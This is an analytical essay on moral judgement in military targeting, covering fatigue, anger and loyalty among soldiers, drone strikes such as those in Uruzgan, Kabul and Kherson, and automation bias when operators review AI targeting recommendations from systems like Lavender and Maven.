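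Rested cadets scored about 35 on average for reliance on principles. When tired, they relied less on principles and more on rules, but they did not become noticeably more selfish. Scores fell most among the cadets who had relied most on principles when rested, who had averaged 51. Part of that larger drop may be a statistical effect, because people selected for a high score on one test tend to score lower on another.

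Rules of engagement may still work fairly well when soldiers are tired. A soldier who can no longer weigh principles may still follow a clear rule, and a well-written rule already reflects some moral thought. Fatigue is a bigger problem when an operator must decide whether to hold fire even though the rules permit an attack. No rule requires the operator to spare a fighter who is riding home unarmed, so an operator who has fallen back on rules may never consider it.

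Few operators work in conditions as bad as those on a Norwegian ranger course. *Moral decision-making at night and the impact of night work* tested people during ordinary night work and found the same shift from principles to rules, but it was much smaller. Fatigue also affects some abilities more than others. In another Norwegian study, from 2005, naval cadets who had hardly slept took 46% longer than rested ones to plan a rescue, and experts rated their plans lower. But the tired cadets made fewer procedural errors and judged the quality of their own plans more accurately.

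In *The effects of 53 hours of sleep deprivation on moral judgment*, Killgore and colleagues kept a small group of active-duty military personnel awake for more than two days. Sleep loss changed some people's willingness to accept solutions that violated their own moral beliefs, though those who scored high on a test of emotional intelligence changed less. Physical effort may also affect moral judgment. In *It's Harder to Push, When I Have to Push Hard*, Weippert, Rickler and colleagues (2018) gave moral dilemmas to 32 men on exercise bikes and found that exertion altered their reasoning and decisions.

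All these written dilemmas are weak evidence in one respect, because they tell the reader the facts and that there is a moral problem. Larsen's cadets had to notice these things for themselves, and many didn't. Someone who reasons well about a dilemma on paper may fail to recognise one in the field. There is also little research on the subject. The review *Examining the Effects of Sleep Deprivation on Decision-Making* found only a few studies of ethical decisions.

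Rest is the obvious remedy, and an operator behind the lines can get it more easily than an infantryman. For soldiers who can't rest, *Battlefield ethics training* argues for putting ethical problems into hard field exercises, so that they practise judging while exhausted.

### Anger and loyalty

Failures of will are harder to study because researchers depend on people admitting that they did wrong. The best-known attempt is *Mental Health Advisory Team (MHAT) IV Operation Iraqi Freedom 05-07* (2006), an anonymous survey of 1,320 soldiers and about 450 Marines that US Army medical staff carried out in Iraq between late August and early October 2006. It was the first survey in the series to ask about ethics.

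The Sun Journal reported that only 47% of soldiers and 38% of Marines agreed that all non-combatants deserved dignity and respect. The Los Angeles Times' *Long tours in Iraq may be a minefield for mental health* reported that 41% of soldiers and 44% of Marines considered torture acceptable if it would save a comrade's life. The roboticist Ronald Arkin came to believe that machines could do better, partly because of figures like these.

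The answers about conduct were less alarming but still bad. Of the soldiers, 37% said they had insulted or cursed civilians to their faces, 13% had unnecessarily damaged or destroyed property, and 6% had unnecessarily hit or kicked a civilian. Dawn put the share of all troops who had mistreated civilians at about 10%, which is hard to reconcile with the 13% of soldiers who admitted to property damage alone.

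Most of these soldiers did not hit anyone, so a hostile attitude often did not lead to violence. Loyalty may have been the bigger problem, since only 44% would report a member of their unit for injuring or killing an innocent civilian. In a Canadian survey of troops deployed to Afghanistan between 2008 and 2010, between 85% and 97%, depending on the task force, said they would or might intervene to stop a comrade from mistreating a civilian. It is easy to say that one "might" intervene, but many soldiers who won't report a comrade may still be willing to stop him.

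When the American findings were released, the acting surgeon general said that soldiers with high levels of anger, heavy combat experience or symptoms of mental illness were nearly twice as likely to mistreat civilians, according to *U.S. Marines unlikely to report civilian abuse* (2007). These factors often occur together, so the comparison could not establish which of them raised the risk.

Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues (2011), in *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment*, tried to separate them and find out whether training could help. They studied a brigade of about 3,500 soldiers in Iraq, halfway through a 15-month deployment. Officers taught the subordinates directly below them, who taught their own, until the training had reached everyone. Each group watched and discussed clips from war films in sessions of 60 to 90 minutes. One clip, from *Black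 Hawk Down*, was about deciding whether a child is a combatant.

The researchers compared 397 soldiers surveyed anonymously before the training with 421 surveyed three to four months after it.

| What soldiers reported | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Insulted or cursed civilians to their faces | 29.7% | 20.7% |
| Damaged or destroyed property needlessly | 13.6% | 5.0% |
| Hit or kicked a civilian needlessly | 6.1% | 3.3% |
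| Saw a unit member mistreat a civilian | 8.6% | 2.9% |
| Met an ethical situation and did not know how to respond | 30.0% | 11.2% |
| Would report a unit member for mistreating a civilian | 36.0% | 58.9% |
| Would report a unit member for injuring or killing an innocent civilian | 41.6% | 64.4% |

The fall in hitting and kicking could be due to chance, but the other changes in the table are too large for that. The share who said that their unit ignored the rules of engagement barely changed, from about 3% to just under 3%. The training seems to have helped soldiers reason about familiar situations and, judging by their willingness to report, made them less influenced by loyalty.

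There was no untrained group for comparison, so something else in those months could have caused the improvement. Warner and colleagues reply that soldiers' conduct usually got worse the longer they stayed in Iraq. A bigger worry is that the results depend on what soldiers chose to admit. Some may have become more reluctant to admit mistreatment, even anonymously, after their own officers told them it was unacceptable. The questions also covered only harm that "was not necessary", and an angry soldier may sincerely think that a kick was necessary. Neither survey could measure how many civilians were hurt.

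Soldiers who had seen more combat were more likely to mistreat civilians, but post-traumatic stress disorder did not predict mistreatment once the researchers accounted for the amount of combat. Soldiers who spent more than 20 hours a week off base scored about 11 points higher than the others on a 45-point scale of combat experience, and in the researchers' model a difference of that size roughly doubles the odds of mistreating civilians. But only 28 soldiers in the second survey admitted to any mistreatment, too few to rule out a smaller effect of mental illness.

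If heavy fighting itself makes soldiers cruel, keeping operators away from it might do more good than showing them film clips. But soldiers who leave the base most also meet the most civilians, so part of the link between heavy fighting and cruelty may just reflect more opportunities to mistreat them.

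## Does distance improve a drone operator's judgement?

A Reaper crew in Nevada works far from the fighting. Its members are not under fire, and they go home at the end of a shift. If they are unsure about a man on a road, they can often watch him for hours while a lawyer considers the case. If fear, exhaustion and grief are what impair judgement in combat, this crew should judge better than infantry.

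Enemark's *Drones, Risk, and Moral Injury* sets out the arguments on both sides. Supporters of drones describe an operator who makes "measured, calm, well-reasoned decisions" and can call off a strike if a child wanders into view, whereas the pilot of a fast jet may not notice the child. The political theorist Marcus Schulzke adds that soldiers on the ground sometimes attack imagined threats, a mistake that drone operators have less reason to make because they are in no danger.

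The Dutch researchers Lambèr Royakkers and Rinie van Est accept that fear, anger and vengefulness have led to many atrocities on ordinary battlefields. But they worry that remote operators, whom they call "cubicle warriors", may be "too relaxed, too unaffected by killing", and may do things from an office that they would never do in person. Philip Alston, a former UN expert on unlawful killings, warned of a "playstation mentality".

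Both sides could be right about different operators. Calm may help an operator who wants to avoid a mistake, but it may also make killing easier for one who doesn't care.

### Killing ladybugs by video

The psychologist Abraham Rutchick and his colleagues ran what they describe as the first experiment on whether remoteness makes people kill more. They built a machine that appeared to grind up ladybugs, which they chose because people like them. According to Pacific Standard's *Physical Remoteness Makes Killing Easier*, 317 students took part, though the university's announcement says more than 330. Each received ten ladybugs in clear plastic capsules and had to kill at least two, supposedly to test the machine, but could kill all ten.

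Some students sat two feet from the machine. The others operated it remotely, seeing and hearing it over a video link. The researchers told half of the remote group that the machine was fairly close and the other half that it was on the far side of the country. The machine was fake and did not kill any ladybugs.

Students who used the video link killed more ladybugs than those in the room. It made little difference how far away they thought the machine was, so Rutchick and his colleagues concluded that psychological remoteness mattered more than physical distance. CSUN Today's *It Is Psychologically Easier to Kill from a Distance* (2017) reports that the students who killed more had fewer negative feelings about it. The killing may have numbed them, or less squeamish students may have killed more.

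The experiment supports the claim that a screen makes killing easier, at least when the victim is an insect. It is much weaker evidence about judgement, because there was no correct number of ladybugs to kill, and students who killed more of them had not misidentified them.

The students had also only just seen their ladybugs for the first time, whereas a Reaper crew may follow a man for days and see him eat, pray and play with his children. If psychological remoteness is what matters, a good camera could reduce it, and the crew might feel closer to their target than an artillery crew feels to a target a few miles away.

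### What the crews feel afterwards

Few drone operators have described their work in public, but those who have generally reject the comparison with video games. Scott Swanson fired a missile in the first intercontinental drone strike, over Afghanistan in October 2001. Thirteen years later he still remembered a body flying through the air like a ragdoll, and wrote that the attack "felt nothing like a video game".

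Brandon Bryant operated the cameras on American drones from 2007 to 2011. When an interviewer asked whether he had post-traumatic stress disorder, he said his problem was more one of moral injury. Enemark says people suffer this injury when they judge that they have betrayed their own beliefs about how a good person behaves. Even a lawful strike can cause it. He thinks drone crews are at particular risk because they kill without being in danger themselves, move between war and home every day, and see their targets closely enough to recognise them as human.

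In one medical study Enemark cites, 4.3% of 1,084 US Air Force drone operators had symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder, compared with 10–18% of military personnel returning from deployment. Another, covering 2003 to 2011, found that drone operators had psychological problems at about the same rate as pilots of crewed aircraft who had deployed to Iraq or Afghanistan.

These figures suggest that drone crews are not especially traumatised, but they are hard to reconcile with the idea that crews feel nothing. Neither study identified the cause of the problems, and long shifts and fatigue may account for some of them. Those shifts also weaken the case for calm judgement, because crews far from the battlefield still get tired. Moral injury is not the same as post-traumatic stress, so a survey of symptoms could miss it.

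An operator's remorse after a strike is not evidence that they judged well beforehand, because someone horrified by what the missile did may still have misread the video.

Peter Lee's interviews with British Reaper crews, the basis of his book *Reaper Force* (2018), are more relevant to how crews decide. Lee describes a "distance paradox", in which crews thousands of miles away can become more involved with the people below than the pilot of a jet overhead. Some interviewees told him they had declined to fire. The acting sergeant who insisted that a parcel on a motorbike was a child also comes from his research. Her crew had time to look again, unlike Ray Ramos's platoon on the ridge in Khowst.

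These stories show that remote crews can hold back, but not how often they do. Crews may also find it easier to tell researchers about the shots they are glad they didn't take. Official inquiries have the opposite bias, because they usually follow strikes that went badly wrong.

### Three vehicles in Uruzgan

On 21 February 2010, American special forces and Afghan troops were carrying out an operation in Khod, a village in Uruzgan province in southern Afghanistan. A crew in Nevada flying a Predator, the Reaper's smaller predecessor, spent several hours following three vehicles that seemed to threaten the soldiers. Everyone in the vehicles was a civilian from poor villages in neighbouring Daikundi province, according to Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (1)*, a detailed reconstruction of the strike.

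Analysts in Florida watching the same video reported seeing children. Transcripts that the US government later released show that the crew resisted the report. The camera operator doubted that children would be out at that hour, and the pilot complained that the analysts were quicker to report children than rifles. By the time the information reached the soldiers, it referred to adolescents instead of children.

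Major General Timothy McHale, who led the army's inquiry, found that the crew's inaccurate reports led the special forces unit to believe the vehicles held "only armed military age males" (quoted in SunniOnline, 2010). The convoy had by then turned away from Khod, but the Americans took this for an attempt to outflank them. The ground commander ordered an attack, and helicopters fired on the vehicles. U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010) put the toll at up to 23 dead and 12 injured.

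Lawrence Journal-World's *U.S. drone crew blamed for deaths of Afghan civilians* reports that the helicopter crews stopped after the first salvo because they saw brightly coloured clothing, a sign that women were present. They noticed the clothing only after they had fired, and perhaps only because the survivors were by then outside the vehicles, so being closer than the drone crew in Nevada may not explain why they stopped.

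McHale called the Predator crew's reporting "inaccurate and unprofessional". The crew had "ignored or downplayed" information that the convoy might not be an attacking force, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010). He also blamed two command posts, which should have analysed the crew's reports and given the ground commander an independent assessment. After the strike, the command posts waited nearly 12 hours to report the likely civilian deaths. The military reprimanded four officers and gave two junior officers letters of admonishment, according to Stars and Stripes' *Report faults drone crews in attack that killed Afghan civilians*.

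The judgement in Uruzgan failed between seeing and reporting, so a better camera would not have fixed it. The camera had picked up the children, and trained analysts had noticed them. The crew then disputed the sighting, and the commander who had to decide received a weaker version of it.

The drone crew were in no danger, so fear for their own lives cannot explain why they misread the convoy. They may well have been afraid for the soldiers at Khod, though. Distance removes the danger to the operator but not the wish to protect other people, and that wish can also make a harmless convoy look like an attack.

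### Eight hours in Kabul

On 26 August 2021, a suicide bomber at Kabul airport killed 13 American service members and at least 170 Afghans. Intelligence indicated that more attacks were imminent. Three days later, American forces tracked a white car around the city for eight hours because they thought the driver was preparing to bomb the airport. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation. A drone fired a missile at the car in the courtyard of his family's home, killing three men and seven children.

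Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, interviewed 29 people under oath, including 22 who had been directly involved in the strike. The U.S. Air Force's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021), a summary of his classified report, says those involved genuinely believed the car was an imminent threat. Said found no violation of the law of war. He attributed the deaths to errors in carrying out the strike, poor communication and *confirmation bias*, the tendency to interpret new evidence as support for what one already believes.

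The main error came early, when the people following the car decided that it belonged to a bomber. After that, they could interpret almost anything Ahmadi did as part of a plot. When he loaded water containers, for example, they thought these might be explosives. Watching for longer did not help because they did not use the time to check whether they had the wrong man. The crew of the Vincennes had made much the same mistake in a few minutes.

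Those involved also misjudged who was in the target area just before the strike. A child was visible on the surveillance video minutes before the missile hit, according to The Washington Times (2021). The Air Force wrote in its summary that what is clear in hindsight was "understandably less so in real-time". That is probably true of the child, but it is harder to accept as an excuse for the eight hours before.

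Said recommended procedures to reduce confirmation bias, better sharing of information during a mission, and a review of how forces check for civilians before a strike. One way to reduce confirmation bias might be to have somebody argue throughout the day that the suspect is an ordinary man running errands, as the suspect in Kabul was.

Said also told reporters not to draw conclusions about other drone strikes from this "very unique" one, which took place under great pressure. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* finds it hard not to, and asks whether the program's basic methods are sound. The Uruzgan strike eleven years earlier supports that doubt, because people had also watched civilians for hours and concluded that they were fighters, without a recent bombing or a chaotic evacuation. But two disasters cannot establish how often remote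 crews get it wrong, since nobody investigates the cases in which a crew kept watching and so spared a civilian.

### Are these honest mistakes?

Stars and Stripes (2021) reported that Said called the Kabul strike "an honest mistake". In *Drone Warfare, Civilian Deaths, and the Narrative of Honest Mistakes*, the philosophers Talbert and Wolfendale argue that few if any civilian deaths from American drone strikes should be excused this way.

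They do not accuse crews of meaning to kill civilians. They think blame depends on the attitude that an action expresses, so ignorance does not excuse people who didn't care enough to check whether they were about to hurt someone.

Talbert and Wolfendale propose judging how much care is enough by the principle that all non-combatants have an equal claim not to be harmed, other things being equal. American planners should therefore take at least as much care over Afghan civilians as they would find acceptable from an enemy whose attacks put American civilians at risk. Talbert and Wolfendale think current practice falls far short of this.

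The political scientist Neta Crawford distinguishes genuine accidents, which nobody could reasonably have foreseen, from what she calls systemic collateral damage. There, each death may look like an accident, but the military's rules and habits make such accidents predictable. She points out that civilian deaths rose and fell as the United States changed its rules of engagement and procedures, so they can hardly all have been inevitable.

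The argument works well against the crew in Uruzgan, who had a report of children and tried to explain it away. That looks like a lack of concern, even if they believed what they were saying.

The Kabul strike is a less clear case. American commanders would probably not have fired a missile into a family's courtyard in Virginia on the same evidence, but police there could have stopped the car and looked inside, and American forces in Kabul had no such easy option. That difference doesn't explain why nobody seriously tested the theory that Ahmadi was a bomber.

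Talbert and Wolfendale's argument is strongest when applied to the military as an institution, because a commander's belief can be honest, and reasonable given the information that reaches him, even when the procedures that filter the information are careless. The ground commander at Khod may have been in this position. "Few if any" therefore seems more plausible as a judgement on the military as a whole than on each person involved in a strike.

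### The hunters of Kherson

The Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine found in *They are hunting us* (2025) that Russian drone operators were attacking civilians in Kherson on purpose, not mistaking them for soldiers. Its investigators interviewed 91 people from the area and examined more than 300 videos. Since July 2024, operators on the Russian-held bank of the Dnipro had been flying small drones across the river to attack people who were walking dogs, waiting for buses or driving to work. Most of the attacks took place in daylight, when the operators could see clearly whom they were following.

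In January 2025, a 33-year-old man noticed a drone behind him and hid under a tree. The drone stopped above him and dropped an explosive, which badly injured his leg as he jumped aside. Operators also attacked ambulances. In some attacks on cars, they waited for the passengers to open the doors before dropping the explosive, which probably made the blast deadlier. These operators used the ability to watch and wait, which is supposed to be the drone's moral advantage, to hurt more people.

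The Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine reported in October 2025 that the attacks stretched more than 300 kilometres along the river. Local authorities counted over 200 civilians killed and 2,000 injured since July 2024. Often one drone made a hole in the roof of a house, another dropped an explosive through it, and others hovered nearby to keep people from putting out the fire. The commission concluded that this was part of a coordinated policy to drive civilians out. It also looked into Russian allegations of Ukrainian drone attacks on civilians, but could not reach a conclusion because it had no access to the area and Russia did not answer its questions.

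The Russian drone attacks in Kherson seem to strongly support the cubicle warrior thesis. Telegram channels linked to the units involved posted video-game-style footage of the attacks, often set to music, and called the operators "hunters". A senior doctor in Kherson also compared the attacks to a video game.

But the screen is at most part of the explanation. The operators were just across a river, and soldiers have massacred civilians at close range throughout history. The operators' conduct also seems to have depended on their commanders. The UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine's *Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict* (2026) recorded no civilian casualties from attacks in the Kherson region during a local ceasefire in October 2026, though mines still caused some. Ukrainian officials told Euronews that the attacks resumed once the truce ended (*Russia resumes attacks on Ukraine's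 Kherson region after truce ends, Kyiv says*, 2026).

A human operator chose each of these targets, and having one protected no one. Requiring an operator ensures that a person makes the choice, but not that the person cares about civilians or serves in an army that wants its operators to care. It does leave someone to prosecute, and the commission has identified individual operators and their commanders, though no court can imprison them unless they are arrested.

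### May an operator refuse?

Soldiers must already refuse plainly unlawful orders. Enemark (2023), in *Enhanced Ethics for Military Users of Armed Drones*, would go further. Under his principle of Operator Discretion, an operator could formally refuse to take part in a lawful strike, even after a commander had authorised it, if the operator reasonably believed that this particular killing was morally wrong.

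Enemark wants to protect operators from moral injury. An operator who watches someone on camera may become unwilling to kill them, while colleagues and commanders watching the same video expect the strike to go ahead. A formal right to refuse would make it easier for the operator to resist their pressure.

The right to refuse a strike would probably not have saved anyone in Uruzgan or Kabul, because the people who could have refused apparently believed the strikes were justified. It also would not have restrained the operators in Kherson who enjoyed the hunt, though it might have helped any who did not. It would be most useful to someone like the acting sergeant, who had to persuade the others in the room. A pilot with this right could withhold the shot without persuading them.

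A refusal could leave soldiers on the ground without help. Under another of Enemark's principles, armed drones could attack only to defend people who face an immediate threat of serious harm, which is the work that crews find easiest to justify. Operators would then have fewer reasons to refuse, but any refusal might lead to someone's death.

A commander could also give the job to another crew, as Robert Graves handed his rifle to the sergeant when he didn't want to shoot the man in the bath. The operator who refused would avoid the moral injury, but the target would still die. To protect the target as well, the rule would need to require the commander to reconsider the strike before reassigning it.

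## Do operators still judge when a machine recommends the target?

A right to refuse a strike helps only an operator who has doubts about it. Software that recommends targets may leave the operator with no doubts, or no time to look into them. *Automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, can lead an operator to attack something the software wrongly flagged or overlook something it failed to flag.

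People also make the opposite mistake, *algorithm aversion*, and reject a machine's output when they should have trusted it. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, give the USS Vincennes as an example and write that its Aegis system had correctly identified an airliner. Aegis could not identify airliners, but the crew did overlook the plane's altitude, which their consoles showed correctly.

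### How the bias arises

Operators often have good reason to trust a machine at first. One who has watched the software get 95 of 100 targets right can reasonably expect it to be right about the next, and so has less reason to look closely. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more errors from trusting an aid too much when it was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. So an operator is probably less likely to catch each mistake a better system makes, even though it makes fewer of them.

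Workload and time pressure make this worse. Schwarz, in *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control*, uses the roboticist Noel Sharkey's distinction between the slow, deliberate reasoning people use for weighty decisions and the fast, automatic reasoning they use for routine ones. When people reason fast, they push doubt aside, fit scraps of information into a familiar story and overlook gaps in the evidence. An operator whose screen shows a new target every few minutes will tend to treat approval as routine, even though each approval may kill someone.

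Missing evidence is especially hard to notice when the operator sees only what the software shows. Schwarz describes an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from dogs but was detecting the snow behind the wolves. Someone who saw only the label "wolf" could not have known this, and would have needed the picture to judge the animal for themselves.

Schwarz points out that AI systems need frequent updates, so what operators learn about a system's faults through practice may soon be out of date.

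### Experiments with simulated targets

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) tested how far people would follow a machine whose advice was worthless. Participants in a simulated drone mission saw eight pictures in a row, each shown for about two-thirds of a second with a symbol marking it as enemy or civilian. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember whether it had been marked as enemy or civilian.

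A robot randomly agreed or disagreed with each participant's answer. The participants then answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. The robot had told them it could make mistakes, and the researchers had reminded them that errors could kill children.

| | Laboratory (135 people) | Online (423 people) |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that were correct | 72% | 65% |
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58% | 67% |
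| Changed their decision about firing when the robot disagreed | 62% | 67% |
| Final identifications that were correct when the robot disagreed | 54% | 41% |

The robot's appearance mattered little. Even with a plain machine that showed its answers in a text box, people changed 65% of their identifications when its answer differed from theirs.

The participants were more likely to keep an answer they felt sure of, and less willing to change their answer from civilian to enemy than from enemy to civilian, so they were not simply careless. The online participants also rated the robot as better at the task than themselves, and people who believe that ought to defer to it.

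Their mistake was the belief itself, which they had little chance to correct because nobody told them which answers were right. A robot that was right 95% of the time would disagree with a person who was right 70% of the time in about four rounds out of 12. This one disagreed in about six, a difference that participants could easily miss. Holbrook and colleagues add that their task does not resemble real military procedures, and they did not test soldiers.

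In a larger experiment, described in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) gave 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden plane belonged to their own forces or an enemy. A human analyst or an AI algorithm then usually gave advice, which was right or wrong at random. People who received advice changed their answers 23% of the time.

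People with a middling knowledge of AI relied on it most. The estimated chance of switching to match the AI rose from 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI to 25% at the peak, then fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think beginners know enough to be impressed by the technology but not enough to recognise its limits. People also switched more on difficult rounds, and less if they had done well during practice.

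These figures measure reliance more than bias, because some of the advice was correct. When the researchers described the adviser as thoroughly tested, people switched more often for a human adviser than for an AI. Some of what looks like automation bias may therefore be ordinary deference to anyone who seems to know better.

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 US Army cadets at West Point and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. When an AI gave wrong advice about a plane whose features were visible enough to check, cadets had an estimated 8.3% chance of following it, compared with 18.2% for the others. The cadets also followed a well-tested adviser nearly twice as often as one still in testing, while the others followed both at nearly the same rate.

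Training may explain the difference, though Kahn and colleagues do not claim to have proved it. The cadets were volunteers who earned bonus points for taking part, and they took the test three years after the public. The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials. That figure seems to include people whose first answer was already right and so agreed with the advice, which makes it poor evidence of algorithm aversion.

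Holbrook's participants followed the machine far more often than either of these groups. The rates are not directly comparable, because the West Point study includes trials in which the person had already made the same mistake as the AI. But much of the gap is probably because the cadets could look at the plane again, whereas Holbrook's participants had only their memory of a picture. If so, an operator needs both scepticism and something to check the recommendation against.

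### Advice about right and wrong

Recognising a plane is a question of fact, whereas *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a machine's advice also changes how people weigh lives. For three months, 62 US military cadets worked through command exercises, 41 with a humanlike robot assistant and the rest with a human one.

The cadets then considered five options in an imaginary war. At one extreme, they could sacrifice all the soldiers to save all the civilians, with 6 million deaths. At the other, they could sacrifice all the civilians to save all the soldiers, with 4 million deaths. The assistant advised them to minimise total deaths, and 30 of the 62 changed their answers. It then gave the opposite advice, to protect civilians even if more soldiers died, and 28 of those 30 changed again, including 16 who returned to their original answers.

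The robot and the human were about equally persuasive. No control group answered the question three times without advice, so some cadets might have changed their minds anyway. Drone operators also won't face a choice between millions of deaths. Still, many cadets seem to have been swayed by whichever consideration the assistant had just mentioned. A targeting screen that shows a target's military value in large type and omits who lives nearby could have a similar effect without giving any moral advice.

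Software may also change how responsible an operator feels. Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, argues that an interface can create a *moral buffer*, a psychological distance that lets people separate themselves ethically from their actions. She thinks the problem is worse when users see the interface as a legitimate authority. An operator can then feel that the computer chose the target, while the people who built it assume that the operator did.

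The moral buffer differs from physical distance, because even an operator near the target may see only an icon and a score. None of these experiments measured the buffer directly, so the idea is plausible but has less evidence behind it than automation bias does.

### Two aircraft and a list of names

Evidence from real wars is harder to interpret because an operator's bias is hard to separate from faulty equipment and bad orders. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents partly to failures in the Patriot's automated tracking and in the equipment that distinguishes friendly aircraft from enemy missiles and planes. They describe a series of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated aid. Established practice favoured the automated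 settings, which made it easier for that error to lead to a shootdown.

The crews may have trusted the Patriot too much, but their organisation had made trust the default. Disagreeing with the machine could also have been dangerous, because an operator who dismisses a warning of an incoming missile may be among the first to die if the warning is right.

Israel's Lavender software recommended people as targets during the war in Gaza. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 reported, citing unnamed intelligence officers, that operators often spent about 20 seconds on each person Lavender had marked, mainly to confirm the target was male. According to the magazine, the army knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorists and said that analysts had to examine each target independently.

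Kahn and colleagues, citing a later Washington Post investigation, think the reports of checks lasting seconds were probably wrong. They say the army's use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence its commanders would accept. Outsiders cannot settle this without the military's records. But even if the checks took longer, operators may not have exercised much judgement. If commanders had already decided how much certainty was enough, a reviewer who spent ten minutes on a file might only have confirmed that it met the threshold.

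### A thousand nominations

Suppose a system nominates 1,000 targets and 100 of them are wrong, the error rate +972 reported for Lavender. One reviewer could finish the list in under six hours at 20 seconds per target, but would need 500 hours at half an hour per target.

A careful reviewer rejects 70 of the wrong targets, and a hurried one rejects 10. Careful reviewers also reject some valid targets, so suppose the careful reviewer rejects 90 of the 900 valid ones and the hurried reviewer rejects nine.

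| | Careful reviewer | Hurried reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong targets rejected | 70 | 10 |
| Wrong targets attacked | 30 | 90 |
| Valid targets rejected | 90 | 9 |
| Valid targets attacked | 810 | 891 |
| Share of attacks that are wrongful | 3.6% | 9.2% |

The careful reviewer prevents 60 more wrongful attacks but also prevents 81 more valid ones. Whether that is better overall depends on the targets. Nobody can undo a wrongful attack, but a rocket crew about to fire may kill people while the reviewer hesitates. A fighter asleep at home can usually wait for another look.

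More than half of the careful reviewer's 160 rejections are mistakes, so a commander who counts missed targets could easily conclude that this reviewer is too timid. The hurried reviewer, who agrees with the machine 98% of the time, may look better at the job.

Automation bias is not in itself a reason to prefer a worse machine. If a better system made 20 mistakes in 1,000 nominations, and its reviewer relaxed and caught only two of them, 18 wrongful attacks would remain, fewer than the 30 that got past the careful reviewer of the worse system. But the reviewer would contribute very little to the improvement, and an army would be wrong to count the review as a second full safeguard.

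All these calculations assume that the reviewer could detect any of the mistakes. Suppose instead that half of the 100 wrong targets come from an out-of-date record that both the software and the reviewer rely on. The careful reviewer catches none of those 50 but still catches 70% of the rest, so 65 wrongful attacks remain instead of 30.

If all the mistakes were visible, a second careful reviewer working independently would reduce the 30 missed mistakes to nine. With the shared record, the second reviewer reduces the 65 missed mistakes only to about 55. More time and more people help little when everyone checks the software's conclusion against the same record that caused its error.

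### The school in Minab

The United States used AI heavily in its 2026 war against Iran. Its Maven Smart System combines computer vision with other data to help identify targets. Before the war, according to Kahn and colleagues, an American unit of 20 people using Maven had matched a targeting cell that needed more than 2,000 people during the invasion of Iraq. During the war, Maven reportedly gave senior commanders information in minutes that used to take hours or days, which helped American forces attack thousands of targets in a short period.

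On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN mission reported 157 deaths and cited grounds to believe that the American airstrike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). More than 120 of the dead were reportedly children. The US military had not officially acknowledged responsibility when The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026) appeared in September.

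The best-supported explanation for the Minab school strike is an outdated record. Chennamkulath (2026) explains in *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* that the site had changed, but the military had not adequately updated its intelligence file. People can make that mistake without AI, and Orenstein (2026) analyses the strike as a failure of intelligence in *When Intelligence Fails*.

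AI's role is much less certain. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target. It also cited officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review, who listed overreliance on AI as a contributing cause, along with flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images and staffing cuts. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) repeats these findings, but its headline makes AI sound like the only cause. Until the Pentagon publishes its review, both the recommendation and the overreliance remain allegations, though they come from people in a position to know.

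David Petraeus, a retired American general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. He is probably right, but that does not settle how much judgment the person exercised. If a reviewer had a recent picture of the school and approved the strike because Maven had recommended it, this was automation bias. If the reviewer saw only the old record, even a much more sceptical reviewer might have approved the strike. If the pace of the campaign left nobody time to look for a newer picture, most of the fault lies with whoever set the pace. No public evidence shows which of these happened.

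In *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*, Livingstone (2026) reports that a Ukrainian drone developer said the Minab strike had exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. The weapons were reportedly Tomahawk cruise missiles, which fly to a target that somebody has already chosen. Keeping a person in charge of the missile did not protect against a bad entry in the target list.

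The Yeshiva World reports that US Central Command, which ran the campaign, has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. This could work well if the software compares every file with new images, a tedious job that people tend to skip, but it would achieve much less if the software checked old files against each other.

There is little evidence so far that AI targeting has made American strikes safer for civilians. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, examined early American experiments with Maven in Somalia and found no evidence that AI had reduced civilian harm. Harm rose after the software was introduced, but this does not show that the software caused the rise, because many other things change during a war.

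### What is left for the operator to judge?

In September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Automation bias is one reason, but even an operator who resists it may be judging in terms the software has set.

Schwarz argues that the operator becomes part of a larger system and gradually learns to think as the system requires. She rejects the common view that technology is a neutral tool people use for purposes they have already chosen. Software can work only with what someone has turned into data. It can recognise a chair or a cat fairly reliably, but friendship, enmity and culture are much harder to label, so they tend to be left out. Its predictions also create a sense of urgency, because an operator who is told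 what will happen next is tempted to act first.

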